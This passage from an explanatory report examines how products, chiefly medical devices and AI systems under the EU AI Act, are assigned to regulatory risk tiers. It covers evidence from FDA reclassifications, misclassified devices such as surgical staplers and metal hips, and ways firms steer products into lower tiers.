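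Two countries may also put the same product under different controls at the same time, though their patients and doctors differ.

All of these comparisons measure the effect of controls, which a researcher can use to estimate inherent risk. If controls prevent 90% of dangerous faults and 5% of products still have one, about 50% would have had one without controls.

### Device types moved to a lower class

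Rogers, an economist at Indiana University, has done the most detailed study of such moves. This section discusses the version dated 4 December 2025, and Rogers's *Research Statement* lists the paper as under review at the *Journal of Political Economy*.

The study examines two kinds of moves to a lower device class. On its own initiative, the FDA moved twelve device types from device class III to device class II, including soft contact lenses, digital mammography systems and spinal fusion implants. These devices no longer needed a PMA, but most such moves come with special controls. In 1996 and 1998, the FDA stopped requiring 510(k) clearance for a larger group, including hospital beds and ventilator tubing. Rogers treats these changes as moves from device class II to device class I, although the FDA titled its 1998 notice as an exemption for class II devices.

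Rogers excluded reclassifications that manufacturers had requested, because a firm may ask for lighter rules when it has a new product ready. The timing of reclassifications the FDA initiated seems to have depended more on procedure. Reclassifying soft contact lenses took about ten years, largely because the key data were in manufacturers' confidential applications.

To estimate what would have happened without a move, Rogers used three comparison groups:

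- Matched types, which the FDA never reclassified and which had the most similar averages in the five years before the move. Rogers prefers this comparison.
- Similar types, which treat related conditions and carry comparable risks, such as extended-wear lenses for daily-wear lenses.
- Types moved later, which the FDA reclassified only after the period of the study.

The estimated effect is the change in the moved types minus the change in the comparison group over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends the groups share and permanent differences between them.

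Moving device types from class III to class II increased manufacturers' submissions of new devices by about three per type per year, from a baseline of about one, and more than doubled patent filings. The increase in patenting was less clear for moves from class II to class I, but prices for medical procedures that use the devices fell by roughly 30%.

The table shows the estimated changes in serious adverse event reports, per device type per year.

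| Move | Outcome | Average before | Against matched types | Against similar types | Against types moved later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| III to II | Hospitalisations | 0.25 | +2.97 | +3.07 | +2.86 |
| III to II | Deaths | 0.08 | +0.89 | +1.08 | +0.33 |
| III to II | Life-threatening events | 0.07 | +0.67 | +0.89 | −0.61 |
| II to I | Hospitalisations | 0.14 | −1.77 | −1.12 | −3.39 |
| II to I | Deaths | 0.21 | −0.43 | −0.29 | −0.14 |
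| II to I | Life-threatening events | 0.07 | −0.65 | −0.14 | −7.08 |

The abstract's claim that severe adverse events "do not increase" is too strong for device types moved from class III to class II. Their reported hospitalisations rose by about three a year relative to every comparison group. The increase is statistically significant against matched types, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 5.3, and against all three groups under an alternative estimation method. The evidence that deaths increased is weaker. The interval against matched types runs from just below zero to about 1.9, but the increase is larger and significant when Rogers leaves out types that never had a reported death. Rogers acknowledges in the text that hospitalisations may have risen, and the paper's cost-benefit table counts about one extra death per type per year as a cost.

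These are raw counts, and more people were probably using the devices, so the increase in reports does not necessarily mean that the devices became less safe. In models of proportional changes, hospitalisation reports rose to between three and five times their expected level, and new device submissions rose about sixfold relative to matched types. If use grew about as fast as submissions, it could explain the whole increase in reports. Rogers could link only three of the 12 device types to insurance claims, too few to calculate injuries per procedure.

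### Why the fall in injuries is uncertain

The results for moves from device class II to I look better for safety. The estimated reduction of 1.77 hospitalisations a year can exceed the average of 0.14 only because it is measured against comparison device types, where reports rose a great deal. Reports also rose in the moved types, but by less. Rogers puts the reduction at 61–71% of the level that would otherwise have occurred.

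In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, a set of slides on an earlier version of the paper, Fiedler, a health economist at the Brookings Institution, suggests that reports rose because the FDA's database began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, the year of many of the moves. He argues that differences between the groups before 1996 may therefore be a poor guide to the differences to expect afterwards. The lack of diverging trends before the moves is also less reassuring than usual, because there were so few reports.

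This could create a false improvement. Suppose a moved type causes two serious events a year and its matched type causes six. If the old database captured 2% of events, both types would show almost none and look like a good match. If the new one captures half, they show one and three a year. Reports have then risen by about two more for the matched type than for the moved type, and the method would count this difference as two events prevented by the move, although neither device has changed. The example assumes that the FDA picked the safer of the two types, as it was trying to do. Fiedler similarly asks why the FDA had treated the moved types differently from their supposed matches.

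Rogers accepts that the new reports probably exaggerate the early fall, but serious reports from sources other than manufacturers, which the 1996 change did not affect, also fell. The fall was at least as clear for the 15 moved types where Rogers could divide reports by the number of procedures. However, ten of those 15 are blood tests, so they are weak evidence about equipment that can injure a patient directly.

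Recalls give some independent support. The moved types and their matches had similar numbers of recalls until about seven years after the moves. The moved types then had about half as many as their matches, and the gap lasted two decades. A large hidden difference in danger between the two groups should have shown up sooner. But the recall data begin in 2000, so there is no record from before the moves. A gap that opens so late could also have other causes.

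### Were the moved devices over-regulated?

If injuries do not rise after regulators relax the rules, the old rules may have been too strict. In a 2023 research brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Rogers estimated that if this pattern held for all 2,500 device types then in class II, the benefits lost to regulation could be as high as $55 billion a year.

The main objection is that the FDA did not choose the types at random. In 1996 it used a score based on past injuries, expected use and health benefit. In 1998 it required that a type have no reported deaths in earlier years, and that its safe performance depend on well-understood features. It also looked for types where a change to the device would be easy for users to notice or unlikely to add risk. If the FDA chose well, these types had a low inherent rate for their class. They may have been in too high a tier by the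 1990s, but that doesn't mean angioplasty catheters are. Rogers describes the estimates as applying to lower-risk types within each class, and Fiedler doubts that the results for moves out of device class III apply to much else in that class.

Another objection is that other controls may have replaced the FDA's review. Historically, clearance gave manufacturers some protection against lawsuits by injured patients. Manufacturers had no such protection for devices in device class I, so moving a device into that class raised the expected cost of selling a dangerous product. Rogers argues that this pressure made devices safer. Larger firms became much more likely to file patents that mention safety, while smaller firms, which can escape large damages through bankruptcy, responded less.

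If Rogers is right, the moves did not show how dangerous the devices were without controls, because the courts took over from the FDA. The effect of controls in the formula may have stayed the same or even grown. The same reform could have a worse result in a country where injured patients rarely sue or where the law caps damages.

*Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) complicates this argument. In the year of the first moves, the Supreme Court's decision weakened protection from lawsuits for all of device class II. Devices that stayed in the class therefore also became more exposed to lawsuits, and device types moved in 1998 had less protection left to lose.

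Rogers also examined more than 200 device types that lost the 510(k) requirement in 2015, most of which already had little protection against lawsuits. Serious adverse events did not change significantly, and neither did recalls for up to eight years. Rogers takes this as support for the liability explanation, since safety did not improve when liability stayed the same. The result is also the paper's best evidence that these devices had been over-regulated, because harm did not visibly increase even though the FDA removed a review and no new legal pressure replaced it. However, the FDA had again chosen which types to exempt, and serious events are rare enough that a modest increase could go unnoticed.

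The results also vary with how long a type of device has existed. After a move to a lower class, the share of adverse event reports that were serious tended to rise for newer types and fall for older ones. Rogers estimates that the effect changes from harm to benefit when a device type is about 30 years old for moves from class III to II, and 63 years old for moves from II to I. This fits the idea that premarket review is most useful while people are still discovering how a device fails.

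These ages are too uncertain to use as rules. The estimate of 30 years comes from only 25 device types, including some that manufacturers had asked the FDA to reclassify. The relationship is also weak for moves from device class II to I. The share of reports that are serious can also fall because people file more reports about minor problems.

### Devices approved in Europe and the United States

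Europe and the United States long had different requirements for the same high-risk devices. In Europe, a device had to work as intended and be likely to be safe, and only some high-risk devices needed clinical tests. The FDA generally required clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. Few studies directly compare the results. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* found one earlier comparison of recalls, which a consulting firm did with funding from AdvaMed, an association of device manufacturers.

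*Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that reached the European market between 2005 and 2010. By January 2016, 62 of the 232 devices approved first in the EU (27%) had a safety alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 approved first in the US (14%). After adjustment for time, type of device, regulatory route and company size, the rate of alerts and recalls was 2.9 times as high for devices approved first in the EU (95% interval 1.4 to 6.2). NeuroNews International's *Medical devices available in the EU before the USA* reports that the rate of recalls alone was 4.6 times as high.

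Only 206 of the 309 devices were approved in both the EU and the US, so this is not simply a comparison of the same products under different controls. The other 103 had no US approval and are included in the group approved first in the EU. Some may have failed the trials that the FDA required, in which case the gap partly reflects US controls keeping bad devices off the market. Or manufacturers with weaker evidence may have chosen to launch in Europe, in which case the devices were more dangerous from the start. The adjusted estimate accounts for some of this, because the model had a separate term for devices approved only in the EU, but it can't correct for manufacturers' reasons for launching there first.

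The study also compares devices by order of approval rather than by tier. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* reports that, of the 206 shared devices, about 40% had 510(k) clearance in the US, 21% had a new PMA and 37% had a supplement to an existing PMA. The median gap between approvals was one month for 510(k) devices and 36 months for new PMA devices. A month is too short to learn much about a device, so if the US requirements explain the difference in recalls, that difference should be concentrated among devices that needed a new PMA. Comparing only those devices would be a much better test of the top tier's controls.

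The number of patients using each device may also have differed. Hwang, citing research by Matthew Grennan and others, told TCTMD that European doctors hardly use some devices until trial results appear. If so, devices approved early in Europe would have had few patients at first, and the difference in harm per patient could be larger than the difference in recalls per device.

Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, used the same contrast between EU and US rules to estimate the value of testing. They found patterns consistent with doctors learning useful information from the stricter US requirements. In their model, which weighs this information against delay and cost, they could not distinguish US policy from the best possible one. In an LSE blog post, they estimated that premarket trials should run at least 16 to 17 months longer than the old EU rules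 required. Their evidence comes from cardiac stents, and they advise caution in applying it more widely. Still, their findings make it hard to use evidence from hospital beds and blood tests to argue that premarket trials are unnecessary for high-risk devices.

### What remains unidentified

The natural experiments do not cover the devices for which the top tier mainly exists. The moved and similar device types in Rogers's study include no life-sustaining devices, and only three of the 12 types that left device class III are implants. The FDA is unlikely to exempt devices such as pacemakers from review just to test the effect of reviewing them, so both the effect of its controls on such devices and the devices' inherent risk are unknown. None of these studies measures the chance of detection separately for each device class.

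A researcher can still set a lower limit on the inherent relative risk. If controls prevent at least as large a share of faults in the top tier as in the lower one, and faults in the top tier are at most twice as likely to be detected, the inherent relative risk is at least half the recorded one. For class I recalls, the recorded figure of 6.7 for PMA devices gives a lower limit of 3.4. But the recorded figure was only 2.2 when the count of PMA devices included later design changes, which reduces the limit to 1.1, barely a difference between the tiers.

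The FDA also moves some device types to a higher class after injuries, and these moves could show whether stricter controls reduce harm. They are hard to interpret too, because if injuries were unusually frequent before the move, they may well fall without any new controls.

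## Products placed in the wrong tier

When the FDA moves a type of device to a higher class after injuries, it concedes that the old class was too low. Such moves are slow and uncommon, and they reveal only one kind of classification error. Officials and firms acting in good faith also make other kinds, and each requires different evidence to detect.

### Four kinds of error

| Error | What has gone wrong | Evidence that would reveal it |
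|---|---|---|
| Under-classification | A dangerous product is in a low tier | Harm per use is far above that of other products in the tier |
| Over-classification | A safe product is in a high tier | Harm stays low after a regulator removes the controls, or in a country that never had them |
| Disagreement | Competent assessors put the same product in different tiers | Several assessors classify the same description independently |
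| Drift | The tier suited the original use, but people now use the product for something else | Records of actual use differ from the stated purpose |

Under-classification, or placing a product in too low a tier, is the easiest of these errors to see in harm records. Low tiers have few controls, so recorded harm is close to the product's inherent risk, provided that someone is tracking the harm.

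Over-classification is much harder to detect than under-classification, because a low injury count may only mean that the controls are working, and regulators seldom lower a product's tier unless they already believe the product is safe.

Researchers can measure how often assessors disagree about a product's tier without harm data, so they can do it before the product goes on sale. If the law assigns each product one correct tier, at least one of two assessors who disagree must be wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that the tier is correct, since both may have made the same mistake.

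Drift occurs when a product is classified correctly at first but its use later changes. For example, a hospital might buy software to schedule its cleaners and later use it to decide which emergency patients to see first. An injury record alone would make this look like under-classification. Distinguishing the two requires dated evidence of what people used the product for.

### Staplers, mesh and metal hips

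Surgeons use internal staplers to cut and seal tissue such as bowel. If the staples don't close properly, the patient can bleed or develop a dangerous leak. For decades the FDA classified the stapler as a manual surgical instrument, like a scalpel, which put it in device class I and exempted it from review. The staples it fires were in class II.

In 2004, FDA researchers published a count of surgical stapler reports from late 1994 to mid-2001, which included 112 deaths and more than 2,000 injuries. Staplers stayed in device class I. Many later reports went into a summary system that the public could not see. Kaiser Health News reported in March 2019 that the public database received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions in 2016, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into the summary system.

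That month the FDA told hospitals that it had received more than 41,000 reports on staplers and staples from January 2011 to March 2018. By the end of May it had extended the count to the end of 2018 and included the summary reports, which brought the total to 109,997. It moved the stapler to device class II in October 2021, 17 years after its own researchers' paper.

The revised count raised malfunctions from about 32,000 to 98,404, but deaths only from 366 to 412. The public database had therefore already included about 89% of the deaths. Most of the missing reports were of malfunctions, which can reveal a fault before it kills anyone.

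Transvaginal mesh is a synthetic net that surgeons implant through the vagina to support pelvic organs that have sagged (prolapse). The FDA had put surgical mesh in device class II when its main use was hernia repair. In the 1990s surgeons began implanting it through the vagina to treat prolapse, and in 2002 the FDA cleared the first mesh specifically for prolapse, still in class II. The case began as drift and became under-classification with that clearance.

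In October 2008 the FDA warned doctors that it had received more than 1,000 reports over three years of complications from mesh used in prolapse and incontinence surgery. It received another 1,503 about prolapse repairs alone between 2008 and 2010. The true number of complications was probably much higher. According to the FDA's 2011 review, mesh wore through the vaginal tissue of about 10% of patients within a year, and surgeons did roughly 75,000 prolapse repairs with mesh in 2010. At that rate, about 7,500 of that year's patients would have had this one complication.

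The FDA moved the mesh to class III in January 2016, but manufacturers had until July 2018 to apply for premarket approval and could keep selling it in the meantime. In April 2019 the FDA ordered the last two manufacturers still selling it to stop.

Metal-on-metal hips have a metal ball moving in a metal socket, and wear can release particles that damage the surrounding tissue. They were in device class III, the highest, but the 1976 law let older types of class III device use the 510(k) route until the FDA called for PMAs, which it did not do for these hips for decades. DePuy's ASR hip replacement reached the US market by this route in 2005.

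Australia's joint registry, which records repeat operations as well as first ones, began reporting high failure rates for the ASR in 2007. DePuy recalled it worldwide in August 2010, after about 93,000 patients had received one. In British registry data, 12% to 13% of patients needed another operation within five years, while the benchmark for a good hip was at most 10% within ten years. If the British rate held everywhere, more than 11,000 patients had another operation within five years. The FDA did not require PMAs for metal-on-metal hips until February 2016.

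| Device | Early warning | Change | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical staplers | 2004, paper by FDA researchers | October 2021, device class I to II | 17 years |
| Transvaginal mesh for prolapse | October 2008, FDA notice | January 2016, device class II to III | 7 years |
| Metal-on-metal hips | 2007, Australian registry | February 2016, PMA required | 8 years |

The gaps depend on which warning one starts from, and critics of each device could point to earlier warnings. Anyone who scores tiers by class would count the hip implants as a success, because a dangerous product was in the top tier, but most recall studies score by route to market, and by that measure the implants would be a failure.

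### A device in too high a class

Daily-wear soft contact lenses, which people take out every night, were instead placed in too high a tier. The FDA regulated soft lenses as drugs until 1976, when the new device law automatically put them in device class III. No panel had decided that daily-wear lenses needed the same controls as pacemakers.

The main danger of contact lenses is an infected corneal ulcer, which can damage sight. Poggio and colleagues (1989) found about 4 cases a year per 10,000 users of daily-wear soft lenses and about 21 among the same number of users of extended-wear lenses, which people also sleep in. The FDA moved daily-wear soft lenses to class II in 1994, after the ten-year process that Rogers describes. Stapleton and colleagues later found about 2 cases per 10,000 daily wearers in Australia. Because the two studies used different methods in different countries, they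 can't show that the risk fell, but there is no sign that lighter rules raised it.

At 4 cases per 10,000, a country with 20 million daily wearers would still have 8,000 ulcers a year. The argument for a lower device class is that a PMA would probably have added little for a well-understood lens.

These cases can't show how often the FDA puts a device type in the wrong class, because staplers, mesh and metal hips are famous for having gone badly. Three failures among roughly 1,800 device types would be an error rate of 0.2%, but only if somebody had checked all the others. The three cases leave out types that cause unnoticed harm, as well as types placed in too high a class, which merely cost more than they should.

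The warnings also look clearer in hindsight. Regulators receive millions of adverse event reports, and many clusters in them turn out not to reflect a real problem. To estimate how often regulators put devices in the wrong class, researchers would have to select device types at random and have experts reassess each one from injury and usage data without knowing its current class.

### How many AI systems are hard to classify

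The AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply, so there are no reclassifications to study. There is some evidence, however, on how often classification is unclear.

The best-known figures are now mainly of historical interest. They come from *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) by appliedAI, a German initiative that works with industry. appliedAI used the drafts of the Act then under negotiation to classify 106 systems that companies might use in functions such as marketing, purchasing and human resources.

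| Result | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly prohibited | 1 | 1% |
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |

The high-risk share could therefore be from 18% to 58%, whereas the European Commission had expected 5% to 15%. Uncertainty varied by function. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk, while seven of the ten accounting and finance systems had an unclear classification.

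Many of the doubts were about where a category ends. Predictive maintenance software warns that a machine is likely to break, but it often isn't part of that machine, so appliedAI could not tell whether it was a "safety component". It was also unclear whether software still counts as a safety component if a backup would prevent harm when the software fails. The law requires banks to look for money laundering, so it was unclear whether the software they use for this enforces the law on behalf of the state.

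A single group of assessors could not decide these 42 cases, so they are not evidence of disagreement between assessors. appliedAI reported that, in discussions with EU institutions, most of them seemed likely to end up in the lower tier. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) began with these systems and had grown to 641 by September 2024. The institute cautions that the analysis dates from 2023 and did not consider the exemption in Article 6(3).

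The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026) is the largest count by risk tier under the final Act. It covers 2,451 use cases from 628 German AI startups, collected from public descriptions. The researchers assigned each use case a tier by a vote of five language models, and two human reviewers then checked the result. This left 69 startups (11%) unclassified. Of the other 559, 142 (25%) were high-risk, 147 (26%) had only transparency duties and 270 (48%) were low-risk.

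The two studies used different samples, and the newer one gives each startup the tier of its riskiest use case. A startup with one plainly high-risk product counts as high-risk, even if the tiers of its other products are unclear. The fall from 40% unclear to 11% therefore doesn't show that the final text is four times clearer.

The same rule weakens the study's claim that the high-risk share far exceeds the Commission's estimate. The Commission's 5% to 15% referred to AI applications, while the study's 25% refers to startups, which have about four use cases each. If 7% of use cases were high-risk and spread at random across startups, about a quarter of startups would have at least one. Startups tend to stay in one field, so high-risk uses probably cluster in fewer startups. The share of use cases that are high-risk is therefore likely to be above 7%, but it could still be within the Commission's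 range. The reviewers also ignored the Article 6(3) exemption, which would move some startups to a lower tier.

Several of the unresolved cases depend on facts that a product description leaves out. Software that analyses batteries might be high-risk if it performs a safety function in a power grid, but low-risk if it only helps an owner plan replacements. In a similar workplace example from the institute, shift-planning software may be low-risk if it relies on expected customer numbers, but high-risk if it relies on employees' characteristics.

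### Whether assessors agree

An assessor's background affects which risks they recognise. In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023) classified AI systems under a draft of the Act. Only the computer scientists recognised some of the high-risk cases, and only the legal scholar recognised others. A firm that leaves classification to its lawyers or its engineers alone could miss some of its own high-risk systems.

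Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied how people at one large industrial company classified their own AI systems with an online questionnaire. Eleven people completed it under observation and 67 completed it alone. Twenty-one of the 67 said they had trouble with particular questions, and nine of them named the question behind the Annex I route, which asks whether EU product law requires an outside check. Answering it requires knowing the details of about 20 other laws.

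The AI Act and the EU's machinery law define "safety component" differently, so an engineer who knows the machinery definition may apply the wrong one without realizing it. Several participants misread the questions on prohibited practices and considered how someone might misuse their system instead of what it was for. The study can't measure how often people would classify the same system the same way, because each participant classified a different one.

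Measuring that requires several people to label the same cases. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

RiskNet, the incident dataset by Zhang and colleagues, is one of the few sources to report agreement between reviewers (κ) for labels that include the AI Act's tiers. Two experts independently reviewed the labels of 2,285 incidents, with a third settling disputes, and reached a κ of 0.74, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance alone would produce 40% agreement, a κ of 0.74 would mean the two experts agreed on about 84% of labels.

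Agreement on the legal tier may well be lower than 0.74, because that figure covers every kind of label, including mostly easier ones such as whether a person or an AI caused the harm and whether it happened before or after release. The experts also started from labels that a language model had proposed, and people who edit the same draft tend to agree more than people who start from nothing.

This problem is worse in the startup study, because its reviewers saw the software's classification first. They accepted it for 501 of the 559 startups, and the institute reports this acceptance rate as 89.6% accuracy. The reviewers lowered 49 startups from high-risk to low-risk and raised none. The software may not have missed any high-risk startups, since the institute found that it leaned towards caution. But reviewers who check a list of answers are also less likely to notice a risk that the software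 didn't flag.

### Why incidents are harder to label than systems

The language models Zhang and colleagues tested did poorly at assigning incidents to the AI Act's tiers. The researchers gave the models up to five news summaries per incident and compared their answers with the labels the experts had agreed on.

| Label | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Person or AI as the cause | 65% | 82% |
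| Intentional or not | 71% | 79% |
| Before or after release | 91% | 94% |
| AI Act tier | 50% | 54% |

Training on the experts' labels improved accuracy on some labels but hardly at all on the tier. The larger of two models rose from 65% to 82% accuracy on the cause of the harm but fell from 53% to 51% on the tier. Either the experts applied the tiers inconsistently, or the summaries lack the facts that determine a product's tier.

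The second explanation is probably at least part of the answer, since news stories often omit the purpose that determines the tier. Reporters covering unfair work shifts seldom explain whether the software used customer numbers or employees' characteristics. They are even less likely to mention whether product law required an outside check or whether the provider had claimed an exemption.

Misuse also makes it hard to assign a tier. When a criminal clones someone's voice to steal money, the crime is serious, but the voice-cloning tool may be subject only to transparency rules. A labeller has to decide whether to classify the tool or the crime. This comes up often, because cyberattacks and weapons are the second most common subject in RiskNet, and fraud and manipulation are the third.

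Models do better with a description of the system itself. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) gave a model 339 short descriptions that stated each system's intended use, field and input data. The model chose the right tier for 71%. It correctly classified 89% of the prohibited systems and 88% of the high-risk ones, but only 29% of the minimal-risk ones, mostly because it put too many systems in the limited-risk tier.

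That test was easier than real classification in one respect. Another language model had written the descriptions from the text of the Act, with instructions to produce a given tier, so they often repeat the Act's wording. But Davvetas and colleagues defined limited risk partly by Article 10, whose data rules apply to high-risk systems, so some of the confusion between the lower tiers may come from the test rather than the model. The gap between 71% and 54% is only suggestive, since the two studies also used different models.

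Errors on this scale matter for counts of harm by tier. Zhang and colleagues used the model with 54% accuracy to label all 54,386 incidents in RiskNet. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 incidents truly involve high-risk systems, and the model is right 54% of the time in every tier, with its errors spread evenly over the other three. It would label 231 incidents high-risk, close to the true 200, but 123 of those would belong in another tier. Zhang and colleagues advise against using the labels to judge individual incidents.

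### What the Commission's examples settle

The Commission's draft guidelines contain many worked examples, and these do resolve some old doubts. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High Risk AI Implications for the Workplace*, a law firm's summary, sets some of them side by side:

| High-risk | Not high-risk or exempt |
|---|---|
| Software that scores and shortlists job candidates | A checker that flags discriminatory words in job advertisements |
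| A tool that searches several platforms and builds shortlists for recruiters | Advertising for an employer that isn't tied to a vacancy |
| A platform's ranking of self-employed service providers | A tool that tracks an employer's reputation from anonymised comments |

The example of the self-employed partly answers a question appliedAI raised in 2023 about what kind of working relationship the employment category required. The European Commission also gives reasons that firms can apply to other products. For example, it says a job-matching system can't use the Article 6(3) exemption because its recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see and which vacancies jobseekers see.

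The examples help less where the facts are mixed. The European Commission says that they are not exhaustive and that it may update them. Each example also has to specify what the system does, but the hard cases in the startup study were difficult to classify because nobody outside the company knew what the system did.

General-purpose systems leave the most room for disagreement. The draft's rule on broadly marketed systems applies in particular where high-risk uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable". But the Act also has a category of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which by definition lies outside the intended purpose. Two careful assessors could agree that people will use a writing assistant to compare CVs and still disagree about whether that is part of its intended purpose or a foreseeable misuse. Researchers could test whether the guidelines help by having assessors classify the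 same systems with and without them and comparing agreement between assessors (κ), but no one appears to have done this yet.

In its draft, the European Commission notes that a company may take on the provider's duties under Article 25 if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. This could apply to an employer that turns a document summariser into a tool for ranking applicants.

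That rule depends on someone having changed the system's purpose. It fits less well when millions of users gradually start using a system for something else, as when people turn to a general chatbot for companionship. The Act's duty to monitor a system after sale applies to high-risk systems, so it does not require the provider of a lower-tier system to find out that its use has changed.

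## How firms steer products into lower tiers

Some products are in too low a tier because their makers steered them there. Firms write the descriptions that determine a product's tier, and a lower tier usually saves them money. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, AI providers that classify a system too high face unnecessary costs and slower innovation, while those that classify it too low risk fines and loss of market access.

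### When a lower tier pays

A firm that considers only profit will choose the lower tier when:

Cost saved > (chance of detection × penalty) + lost sales

The savings include the cost of tests, paperwork and delay. The penalty includes any fine and the expense of fixing the problem afterwards. Sales may fall because some customers want a product that has passed the stricter checks, or because the firm removed a feature to qualify for the lower tier.

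Suppose, with invented figures, that the duties of the high-risk tier would cost a software firm €300,000. If the firm puts its product in the lower tier instead, it expects to lose €50,000 in sales and faces a 5% chance of being caught and paying a €2 million penalty. The expected cost of the lower tier is therefore €150,000, half that of the high-risk tier. The high-risk tier would be cheaper only if the chance of detection were above 12.5%.

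A firm can lawfully move its product into a lower tier by removing the feature that made it high-risk. The firm may lose customers, but the product becomes less dangerous, an outcome legislators may even hope for. If it instead keeps the feature and only rewrites the product's description, it keeps its customers and the danger is unchanged. This is evasion if the firm knows the new description is misleading. Many disputes fall between these cases, with the firm openly relying on an interpretation of the rules that the regulator rejects.

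Relabelling also makes tiers worse at predicting harm. In a hypothetical example, the top tier has 100 products and the lower tier has 900. The products that cause serious harm are 1% of the lower tier, 6% of the 50 top-tier products just above the boundary, and 14% of the other 50 top-tier products.

| Products relabelled into the lower tier | Harm rate, top tier | Harm rate, lower tier | Relative risk | Sensitivity | AUC |
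|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1.0% | 10 | 53% | 0.72 |
| The 50 just above the boundary | 14% | 1.3% | 11 | 37% | 0.66 |
| The 50 most dangerous | 6% | 1.7% | 3.6 | 16% | 0.55 |

If firms move the borderline products into the lower tier, that tier gains a group six times as risky as its other products, and the top tier's share of all harmful products falls from 53% to 37%. The top tier's relative risk rises slightly, because only the most dangerous products remain in it. A researcher who looked only at relative risk would therefore miss the fall in the top tier's share.

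Borderline products are probably the easiest to relabel, but makers of the most dangerous products may have more to gain from relabelling, since their products might fail a strict review. The example also assumes that relabelling doesn't change how much harm a product does. But a relabelled product avoids the top tier's controls, so it may do more harm, and less of that harm is recorded because monitoring is weaker.

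### Wording the intended purpose

The FDA does not enforce most device rules for low-risk products sold for general wellness, such as fitness or better sleep. This gives makers of wearable sensors a reason to describe their products in terms of wellness instead of disease.

In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to Whoop, whose fitness band estimates blood pressure. Whoop presented the feature as a wellness tool. The FDA said that estimating blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so the feature needed authorisation. Whoop publicly disagreed and kept offering it. In January 2026 the FDA revised its wellness guidance to allow some wearables to report blood pressure, provided their makers don't market them for diagnosis or treatment.

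Whoop and the FDA openly disagreed about the boundary between wellness products and medical devices, and the FDA ended up closer to Whoop's position. But someone with high blood pressure who gets a falsely reassuring reading may put off seeing a doctor, whether the product is labeled for wellness or diagnosis.

Calling a product "decision support" can have a similar effect. Since 2016, the US legal definition of a medical device has excluded some software that advises clinicians, provided they can independently review the basis for its advice. Hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis warning system that had no FDA clearance, made by the health records company Epic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the system at the University of Michigan's hospital. Its AUC was 0.63, and it missed two-thirds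 of the patients who developed sepsis.

In 2022 the FDA issued guidance that treated software for predicting sepsis as a device, although a 2026 revision relaxed parts of it. Another company, Prenosis, obtained FDA authorisation for a sepsis tool in 2024. Two products that do much the same job therefore reached hospitals under very different levels of scrutiny.

Classifying products by purpose still makes sense, because the same technology can be more dangerous in one use than in another. A thermometer that reads two degrees low may spoil a roast, but it could also hide a child's fever. However, a firm can change a product's stated purpose more easily than it can change how people use it.

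The European Commission's draft guidelines try to make it harder for firms to place an AI system in a lower tier through wording alone. Under the draft, limits on use must be "clearly, concretely, and coherently described across all materials", including advertising.

### Building a chain of predicates

A manufacturer using the 510(k) route chooses its own predicate, so it can look for the earlier device that makes the comparison easiest. Each new device must be substantially equivalent to its predicate, but the first and last devices in a long chain can be very different. If a part were 5% wider in each device than in the one before, the twentieth successor's part would be about 2.7 times as wide as the original (1.05<sup>20</sup>).

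*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the predicates of DePuy's ASR hip replacement, the implant with the high failure rates described earlier. The chain included 95 devices and went back more than five decades. The earliest included metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had stopped using because too many failed. DePuy did not have to test the ASR in patients before selling it in the United States.

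DePuy also made a hip resurfacing implant with the same metal cup. That version needed a PMA, which the FDA declined to grant in 2009. American surgeons could still implant the cup as part of the hip replacement, because the replacement had 510(k) clearance.

DePuy did all this without having to hide anything from the FDA, which cleared the hip replacement under the rules Congress had written. The FDA has since closed off one way of building such chains. In 2014 it told manufacturers they could not use one predicate to match a device's intended use and another to match its technology. Manufacturers can still lawfully build longer chains of whole devices, even when a predicate has had a serious recall, and such a recall strongly predicts later ones.

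### Splitting a product into parts

The blood-testing company Theranos ran most of its tests in its own laboratories, and the FDA generally did not review tests that a laboratory developed for its own use. The FDA did regulate the small tube in which the company collected blood, but Theranos treated it as a class I device, exempt from review. After an inspection in 2015, FDA investigators wrote that the tube was a class II device and that Theranos was shipping it between states without clearance. The company stopped using the tube for all but one test.

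Patients received one service, a blood test, but under Theranos's classification the FDA would not have reviewed the tube or most of the analysis. Many of the results later proved unreliable.

AI systems are easier to split than physical products. A recruitment system could have one module that extracts skills from CVs, another that compares those skills with a job description, and a third that sorts the results. Its provider might argue that no single module evaluates candidates. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines would treat these modules as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person. The same would apply to AI agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose.

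The law firm Freshfields notes a limited exception for parts that are genuinely separable, perform only procedural or preparatory work, and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose. A tool that converts CVs to a standard file format might qualify. The exception leaves room for firms to build software in modules, which they often have good reasons to do.

### Putting a human in charge

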